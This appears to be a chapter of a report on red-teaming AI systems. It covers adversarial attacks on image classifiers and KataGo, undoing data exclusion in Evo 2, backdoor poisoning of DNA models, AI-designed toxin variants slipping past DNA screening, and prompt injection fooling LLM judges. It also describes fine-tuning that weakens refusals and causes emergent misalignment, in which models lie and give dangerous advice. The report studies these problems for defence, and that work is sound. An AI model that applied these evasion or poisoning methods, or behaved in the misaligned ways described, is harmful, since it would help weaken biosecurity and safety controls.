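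*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four strong, adversarially trained image classifiers. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
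| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even the best classifier lost more than 17 points to changes that a person would hardly notice. These figures cover only one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* cites an earlier benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when attackers could choose the best attack for each model.

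Reznik and colleagues also tested robust classifiers, which are trained to resist small changes to an image, on pictures that were not limited to such changes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust classifiers to give different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made to divide it from another. The average had to be 50%, because a person can side with only one of two classifiers that disagree. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so training the classifiers to resist small changes had not made them judge these pictures as people do.

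### What can a certificate guarantee?

Developers can sometimes obtain a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer for a given input, instead of relying on failed attacks as evidence of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain one for large image classifiers.

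Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top answer is far ahead, a small change to the original image cannot overturn it. The guarantee holds for every change with an ℓ₂ norm smaller than the radius *R*:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*ₐ is a lower bound on the probability of the top answer and *p*ᵦ is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. If *σ* is 0.5, *p*ₐ is 0.9 and *p*ᵦ is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

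The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. With two possible answers, a change of size *d* can reduce the top answer's probability to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, a change of 0.5 could reduce it from 90% to about 61%, and a change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where the lead disappears. The worst classifier is linear, so for the three-pixel detector the formula gives the true distance to the boundary, 0.107.

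Nobody can calculate *p*ₐ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, sampling uncertainty limits the certified radius to about 3.8*σ*.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their 2019 classifiers were correct and certified for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but for 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with the noise level that worked best for a radius of 0.5, and 44% with the level that worked best for a radius of 3.

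The certificate has other limits too:

- It guarantees that the answer will not change, but the answer may be wrong to begin with.
- It covers only small changes as measured by the ℓ₂ norm. Rotating a photograph or putting on a pair of glasses can change far more pixels than the radius allows.
- It applies to the smoothed classifier. The original model remains as easy to fool as before.
- An attacker may still be able to make the top two answers so close that the system declines to answer.

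Formal verification, which uses logic to check a network's calculations, can also provide guarantees, but it takes a lot of computation and works best on small networks. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences against evasion, though all three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Fake faces

Someone trying to fool a bank's camera usually has to put something in front of the lens that works at different angles and in different lighting, because they can't edit the pixels the camera records. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, but many criminals use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the US identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

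A fake shown to a biometric sensor is called a presentation attack. ISO/IEC (2023) sets out how to test defences against such attacks in the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. Two of the main error rates, which VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains, are:

- **APCER** (attack presentation classification error rate): the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine.
- **BPCER** (bona fide presentation classification error rate): the share of genuine users that it rejects as fakes.

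Making a detector stricter lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the two have to appear together.

As with the tumour classifier, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory tries six kinds of fake 100 times each, and the detector accepts silicone masks 30 times but rejects every other fake. The APCER is 5% overall but 30% for silicone masks, and a criminal who learns this will use one. A bank should therefore ask for a separate rate for each kind of fake. It may also want to know how often a fake both passes as a live person and matches the customer's face, since a convincing mask of the wrong person won't open the account.

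The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, such as a criminal showing a deepfake to the camera on a screen. It does not cover feeding the same video directly into the bank's software. It also does not set performance levels. VU Security points out that the "levels" in product advertisements come from the testing programme of a private laboratory, iBeta.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom, describes NIST's own comparison of software that detects fake faces. Paravision, which sells face recognition, says in *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)* that the report describes a type of fake only if several companies' products detected it well. It identifies type 3 as a flexible silicone mask, for example, but does not say what types 1 and 2 are. This avoids giving criminals a list of fakes that work, but a bank also cannot tell from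 the report which fakes its other security measures need to stop.

### Searching for failures in automated driving

Automated driving systems have similar physical weaknesses. Researchers have used stickers to make a classifier misread road signs, and Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that caused vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. A car can also crash without being attacked, because of an unlucky combination of traffic, weather and timing. Testers look for these combinations in simulators, where crashes are harmless.

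To do this, they describe a scenario as a set of numbers, such as the car's speed, the distance at which a pedestrian steps out, the pedestrian's walking speed, the light level and how wet the road is. Five such numbers with 20 possible values each give 3.2 million combinations, and a realistic scenario has many more. A search program therefore runs only a few, measures how close the car came to the pedestrian, and changes the numbers to make the gap smaller. This is the evasion problem again, with a traffic scenario in place of an image. The program only needs data on what the car does, not access to the inside of the driving software.

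A search that rewards crashes will also find some that no car could avoid. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It covers 7.5 metres before braking and about 16 metres while braking, so it needs about 23.6 metres to stop. If it hits a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, something is wrong with the software, but if the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent the crash, and the tester has to ask whether the car should have been going slower.

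The results of such a search do not show how often the car would crash on real roads. If 40 of 1,000 simulated scenarios end in a crash, it does not follow that 4% of real journeys would, because the program was searching for scenarios that cause crashes. To estimate the real risk, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road. They also need evidence that the simulator reproduces what the car's sensors would detect there.

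### How an amateurish strategy beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups of stones by surrounding them and try to control the most territory. Computers have played better than the best humans for years. Go looks like an easy game in which to build a robust AI because the rules are simple and an attacker can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

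Wang and colleagues trained an attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This is a gray-box attack, since the researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its internal values. They began with weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

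The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when that could affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of its next test.

A second attacker, trained against this protected version with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo. In those games, KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. Examining more positions helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

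The second attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and fell only when it was too late to prevent the capture, often one move before it happened.

People could copy the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other players later used the method against several other leading Go programs.

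### Trying to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon became almost useless. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, it used a slightly different form of the attack and won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's type of network. They chose it because KataGo's developer had suggested that the network judged large groups of stones by looking at small areas. The table shows how the strongest ring attacks did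 at the stated amount of search.

| Program | Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on known attacks | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on known attacks, including newer ones | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained by the researchers | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
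| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers also found a different attack, which made the December 2023 version of KataGo needlessly give away two stones. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched further.

The vision transformer also lost games, so the old network design is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake both sides share. They have not proved this, and the cause could lie in deep learning more generally.

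The defences helped, and after the nine rounds KataGo rarely lost to any attacker it had trained against. A new attacker that it had not trained against won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Attacks also took more computation than before, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of them might eventually work. Building that collection is difficult because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

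KataGo shows that a system with a narrow task can still be hard to test thoroughly, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and ordinary play reaches only some of them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Because success in Go is clearly defined, the failure was obvious once it happened, but finding it took an attacker trained against KataGo itself. Developers of other narrow systems need the same kind of test, and they need to train a new attacker after each fix.

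## How are models of DNA and proteins tested for misuse?

A suspicious sequence from a DNA model is only a string of letters, and making the molecule to see what it does could be dangerous or illegal. Red teams for biological models therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as how well a model predicts hazardous sequences or whether other software recognises the ones it designs.

### Letters in, letters out

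A DNA model learns from long strings of the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units. A protein model does the same with the 20 letters for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Evo 2, a leading DNA model, learned by predicting the next letter across about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life.

Biologists can give a DNA or protein model the start of a sequence and have it generate the rest. They can also compare the probabilities it assigns to a normal gene and a mutated one, since a mutation that makes the sequence much less probable is more likely to do damage. Or they can train a small separate program on the model's internal representation of a sequence (the numbers it calculates while processing the letters) to predict, for example, whether a mutation causes disease.

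Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that refusal training and jailbreak tests assume a model that can represent what a user intends and decline to help. A DNA model receives no request in words. It gets the same letters from a vaccine researcher and from an attacker, and it cannot refuse either of them. Developers therefore have to build safeguards into the training data, controls on who can use the model, and checks on its output.

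Testers of DNA and protein models can still borrow one idea from jailbreaking and search for inputs that produce what the developer tried to prevent. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) describes SafeProtein, which applies this idea to protein models and succeeded in up to 70% of attempts. According to Chan and colleagues, red-teamers also got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information, even though its developers had removed such proteins from the training data. An attacker gains little from a copy of a protein that is already in public databases, but the result is evidence that removing the data did not remove the model's ability to produce these proteins.

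Grading is also harder than for a chatbot, because neither people nor language models can reliably judge a sequence by reading it. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, asked five language models to screen 200 sequences, half of them safe stand-ins for toxins. Whether a model gave a verdict depended heavily on the type of sequence, so its verdicts did not measure how well it could screen. A classifier built on a protein model did better on a separate test, catching 72% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless sequences. The sample left a wide margin of error around the 72% figure, from 43% to 89%.

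### Leaving dangerous data out

The main safeguard inside these models is to exclude hazardous data from training. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The model was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in those viruses, which suggested that the exclusion had worked.

Evo 2 also has open weights, meaning anyone can download and change the model's learned values. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with a full copy could undo the exclusion. Their imagined attacker could train the model further on public data, or use a simple program called a linear probe to read information from its internal representations. They first measured three abilities.

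| Ability | Test material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling sequences | 10.2 million sequences from viruses that infect people | Perplexity |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 156,178 mutations that laboratories had already studied | Rank correlation between the model's scores and the laboratory results |
| Predicting virulence | 369 records of how lethal strains of one type of virus were in mice | Correlation between predicted and measured lethality |

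Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each letter:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of letters and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual letter at position *i*. Perplexity is 4 if the model gives each of four letters a probability of 0.25, and 1 if it always gives the correct letter a probability of 1.

The researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses from one genus (a group of closely related species), holding back one species. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, perplexity on the held-back species fell to its level on harmless DNA from Evo 2's original training data. The same happened with a second genus. When they held back a whole genus instead, the ability was much harder to restore. Perplexity fell by about 20% in one family of viruses after 1,000 steps, and did not fall significantly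 in another after 2,000.

Further training also improved predictions about mutations, raising the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of chip time. This is close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. A linear probe reached 0.159 on a similar test without further training of Evo 2. The information was apparently already in the model, but the developers' original test, which used only the model's output probabilities, did not detect it.

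For virulence, the probe learned from just 37 records and predicted the other 332 with a correlation of 0.46. To check how much of this came from Evo 2, Wei and colleagues ran the same procedure on Llama, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's result was 77% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.26. Evo 2 had therefore learned something relevant to virulence, but the probe could achieve a good part of the 0.46 without it.

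### How much did the attacker gain?

These effects are modest. If the measurements followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.164 would mean putting about 55% of pairs of mutations in the right order, compared with 51% before the extra training and 50% by guessing. The extra training brought the model level with an unfiltered model, but the unfiltered model was not very good at the task either. Wei and colleagues say that the recovered abilities are still limited and not easy to exploit for harm.

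The result is more worrying for what it suggests about excluding data as a safeguard. Exclusion has sometimes held up well in language models, even after hostile fine-tuning, and developers might have expected the same in biological models. If a later model learns much more about viruses from the remaining data, the exclusion may be just as easy to undo, and the recovered ability may be useful to an attacker.

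Wei and colleagues advise developers not to rely on data exclusion alone, and to test open models against both further training and probing before release. Their virulence test also gives a reason to measure several abilities. Further training sharply reduced perplexity on the virus but improved virulence predictions by at most 5%, so a tester who tracked only perplexity would have overestimated the attacker's gain. The study covered one model and did not test whether it could generate working viral proteins.

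Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning on human viruses gave the model a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity. They also describe weight locking, which makes an open model harder to retrain. It made standard fine-tuning less effective, but attackers who knew how the lock worked recovered some of the restricted abilities. As with KataGo's defences, tests against familiar attacks gave little indication of how well the lock would withstand attackers who adapt.

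### How many biological models have safeguards?

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor users, filter output or withdraw access. The number of open models therefore indicates how often these safeguards are unavailable. Chan and colleagues cite the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

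The index examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. About 82% had at least one open component, and 61.5% of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. It found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have been more careful with the riskier tools.

These figures count open models, which can still have safeguards. Evo 2, for example, is fully open and still has its data exclusion. But an open model can keep only the safeguards built into its data and weights, and testers have partly undone safeguards of this kind.

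### Poisoned DNA data

Biological models need to be tested for sabotage as well as misuse, because they learn from public databases that accept submissions from researchers around the world. A person can't recognise a corrupted stretch of DNA by reading it, as they might with a corrupted paragraph.

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, planted backdoors in two DNA models, one of them a small version of Evo 2. They inserted a short trigger sequence into some of the training data, always followed by the same meaningless text. With less than 1% of the data poisoned, the small Evo 2 wrote the planted text after the trigger in all 50 test prompts for each of three triggers. Its perplexity on that text fell from above 3 to about 1.01, meaning it predicted the text with near-certainty. On sequences without the trigger, it performed as well as a clean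 model.

A tester is unlikely to find such a backdoor by trying sequences at random, because there are about 1.1 trillion possible 20-letter sequences. The backdoors sometimes also responded to a trigger with one wrong letter, but each trigger has only 60 such variants. Koilakos and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where training data came from and checking that nobody has altered them, as well as testing the finished model.

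Attacking the original training of a large model might be hard. One per cent of Evo 2's nine trillion training letters is 90 billion, far more than anyone could submit unnoticed. However, Koilakos and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough, regardless of the model's size. Nobody has shown whether DNA models behave the same way.

Later stages of training use much less data and are easier to attack. In another experiment, the researchers left Evo 2 unchanged but falsified some of the labels used to train a classifier on top of it to identify harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. In the targeted part of the gene, the chance that the classifier ranked a harmful mutation above a harmless one fell from 85% to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its performance on another part of the gene was largely unaffected.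 A hospital testing such a classifier would therefore need separate results for each region of the gene, just as it would need them for each group of patients when testing a tumour classifier.

### Red-teaming the checks on DNA orders

To turn a dangerous computer design into a real molecule, most people would have to order DNA from a synthesis company. Many of these companies use software that compares each order with known hazardous sequences. Protein-design models threaten this check because they can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, so the software may not recognise the new version as hazardous.

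In 2023, researchers led by Microsoft began testing whether DNA screening software detects AI-designed variants of harmful proteins, and they published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used openly available design software to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening software and used computer models to estimate which variants were most likely to still work.

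The software recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. The "100%" in that headline refers to variants of a single toxin. Some tools performed better than others from the start.

The team handled the weakness as security researchers handle an undisclosed software flaw. It told the affected companies in confidence and helped them prepare patches before publishing, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. After the patches, average detection across all variants rose to 72%, Ticong reports. For the variants most likely to work, it reached 97%, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The second figure matters more for safety, since a toxin that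 no longer works is harmless, but it depends on computer estimates of which variants would work, because the team made none of the proteins.

If each order had an independent 3% chance of escaping detection, someone who ordered ten variants would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one through. They would also almost certainly have several orders flagged, and they would not know whether any variant that got through worked.

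In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by cutting 5,505 of the designs into short fragments, as an attacker might do to disguise an order. Two of the four patched tools worked on fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and the other flagged too many harmless ones, and both improved after upgrades. The test used only designs that at least three of the four tools already detected when whole. It therefore shows that cutting up a recognisable design does not easily get it past the patched software, but it does not cover the designs that had gone undetected before.

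All four tools still depend on resemblance to a known hazard, and they failed when the resemblance was too faint. Wittmann and colleagues think current design software is largely unable to produce working proteins that different from natural ones, and a laboratory study with harmless proteins supports this view. They want new screening methods that predict what a sequence does, because design software will improve, but no such method is ready for use.

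Good software also helps only when companies use it well. Khan and Thorat describe an experiment in which researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, disguised orders for a toxin and a dangerous virus. Most of the suppliers they tried sent the DNA. The industry's consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. This dispute shows how little agreement there is on what counts as a red team breaking the system in this field.

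The researchers on the screening project placed their sensitive data with an independent body that vets access requests, to avoid helping attackers. Khan and Thorat also recommend harmless stand-ins, simulated environments and legal review, but they warn that an exercise made too safe may miss serious weaknesses.

### Are narrow models less dangerous?

People who worry less about specialised biological models emphasise how much the user has to contribute. The user of a DNA model has to work out, without the model's help, which sequence to ask for, whether the output is any good and how to turn it into something that works. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 153 novices, in which access to general language models did not significantly improve the rate at which they completed laboratory tasks related to virus work. A model that produces only strings of letters is unlikely to help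 novices more than one that answers questions.

The opposing argument is that a narrow model can be more capable in its field than any general one. For the same reason, the US government once set a lower computing threshold for reporting biological models than for others. Rapid progress has overtaken expert assessments. *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-enabled biological threats, notes that the National Academies concluded in an April 2025 report that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. That September, researchers published the first working genomes written by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. Chan and colleagues put the number of viable viruses at 16.

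That result falls far short of creating a new human disease. The genomes closely resembled natural ones, and existing screening could detect them. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. They stress that writing a sequence, making a working virus and making a dangerous one are separate achievements, each harder than the last.

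The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. A specialised model offers little to a novice but may help a trained biologist do something they could not do before. Its red team should therefore include trained biologists, because almost any DNA model would look safe in a trial with novices.

### General models on specialist tasks

The argument that specialised models are uniquely capable in their fields is also weakening. Anthropic worked with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics to test Claude Mythos 5.1 on two tasks that would once have required a specialised model or a specialist.

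In the first, the model received RNA sequences with a score for each, but no explanation of what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people with skills in both biology and machine learning. They had two to three hours, and the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools. Over eight attempts, the model's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the human scores, and one attempt beat the best person's. Its average design score was above the 75th percentile.

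The second test used 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein shell, or capsid, of a harmless virus that carries genes into patients' cells. The model had to estimate whether each variant would assemble properly. Using only its own knowledge and reasoning, it outperformed a simple application of ESM-2, the protein model that served as a comparison for Evo 2. The comparison is fairly weak, because a specialist could fine-tune ESM-2 or choose a stronger model, and no people took the test. Still, the result shows that a general-purpose model can beat a specialised one at a task close to what the specialised one was built for.

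Anthropic regards both tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a dangerous ability. It relied largely on the judgement of human experts when it decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, agrees with the decision but objects that fewer than ten experts may have been involved and that no third party assessed the biological and chemical risks. It also suggests that the RNA test may have understated the model's ability, estimating from wages and computing prices that the people had two to ten times more resources than the model. Anthropic's own results give this some support, since the model's scores improved on every measure when it had more time and could read reports of another model's earlier attempts.

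Some specialist tests do not give meaningful scores. In one, a model had to design DNA fragments that would avoid screening and still assemble into something functional. It met all five criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to retire this test because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

General models can also operate specialised ones. In the second Dyno test, Mythos 5.1 had ESM-2 available as a tool in some runs and trained its own protein model in others. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents beat the median expert on a benchmark of DNA design, screening evasion and laboratory automation, and that a robot successfully assembled DNA by following one model's instructions. An agent that can choose the tool, prepare the input and interpret the output supplies some of the expertise that people previously needed to use specialised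 models.

Chan and colleagues recommend testing an agent and its tools together, partly because the software around a model can give users help that the model alone would refuse. Jailbreak tests also become relevant again because the agent takes requests in words. So do tests for prompt injections, which an attacker could hide in a scientific paper or a database that the agent consults.

One possible safeguard is to check an agent's plan before it reaches the laboratory. Ali and colleagues built such a check for plans to edit human genomes. When they tried open-weight language models as judges, prompt injection made the models approve plans they had previously blocked. Their own system follows fixed rules and ignores the free text around a plan, so the injections had no effect on it. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all came from three templates. The upper bound on its rate of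 wrongful refusals is about 1% if each plan counts as a separate test, and 63% if each template does.

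## What must be tested when a general model is fine-tuned or deployed for one job?

A hospital that buys a "booking assistant" usually gets a general-purpose model with a new name and a set of instructions. The model can still write computer code, answer questions about drugs or draft a convincing fake email from a bank, though the hospital wants none of this.

Builders can adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights, or by adding instructions, data and tools without changing the weights. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and tools give the model new ways to do harm, so a builder can't rely on the original developer's test results alone.

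### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In fine-tuning, a developer collects example requests with good answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. For each example, the training tries to reduce

−ln *p*(answer | instructions, request)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. If the examples are all recipes and office emails, nothing in this formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests for malware. It may go on refusing anyway, but somebody has to check.

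Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on popular collections of ordinary requests and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 prohibited uses, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

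The damage varied by subject. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker areas, so a builder who rechecks only one or two subjects may miss the worst damage. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of reply about 20% of the time.

Those models are now old, but researchers have found similar effects in newer ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they are based on. In three-turn conversations, the smaller medical model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for its base model, and the larger scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training a Llama 3.1 model on harmless medical questions substantially weakened its refusals.

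Medical training does not always have this effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A builder therefore can't tell from the subject of the training data whether fine-tuning will make a model safer, and has to test the model before and after.

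The number of requests needed for that test depends on the size of the change. Fifty harmful requests would probably reveal a rise from 5.5% to 31.8%, but a builder would need about 2,300 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

### When narrow training changes everything else

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in ways that its training examples never showed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

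The insecure code alone did not seem to cause the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the models learned from secure code, or from insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

Estimates of how often fine-tuned models give misaligned answers depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original team reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions it had chosen beforehand.

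Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and repeated both with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the writer would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described killing the person with a gun. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the bad examples from any damage that ordinary fine-tuning does.

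Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned with one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since alignment fell in all four of its models, including two very large Qwen models. But small size does not reliably protect a model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with medical data in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time.

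They also conclude that builders can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early. They tested copies of the model saved during training and found that it learned most of its task before it became misaligned. In the seven training runs where this happened, the last copy without detectable misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average.

How well this remedy works depends on the test used to choose the copy. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 performed about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

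Dubiński and colleagues show how a test can miss the misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

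The trigger can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

A hospital would not choose the deliberately bad data used in these experiments, but large collections of real documents often contain some bad examples, and Dubiński and colleagues found the effect with as little as 5% insecure code. Red-teamers therefore need to see the training data and write some of their tests in the same style. For a model trained on discharge letters, they should put harmful requests inside discharge letters as well as in ordinary questions.

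### Which earlier results still hold?

A builder can reuse a test result if nothing that could affect it has changed. Results from tests of dangerous abilities usually stay valid longer than results from tests of safeguards. Training a model on insurance claims is unlikely to improve its abilities in virology, so the original developer's measurement of its biological knowledge should still be roughly accurate. But the same training could weaken the model's safeguards, making it more likely to reveal information it could already produce.

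| What the builder changes | Results that usually carry over | Tests to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tests of dangerous abilities | Refusals under the new instructions; attempts to override them; errors in the field |
| Data sources and tools | Tests of the model's knowledge | Prompt injection through each source; misuse of each permission; leaks of private data |
| The model, by fine-tuning | Tests of abilities far from the new field | Refusals in every area of harm; jailbreaks; broad misbehaviour; dangerous abilities in or near the new field |
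| The model, by switching to another | The threat model and the test cases, but not the scores | Everything |

Instructions belong in the table because they can greatly change how often a model helps with harmful requests, as the results for Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

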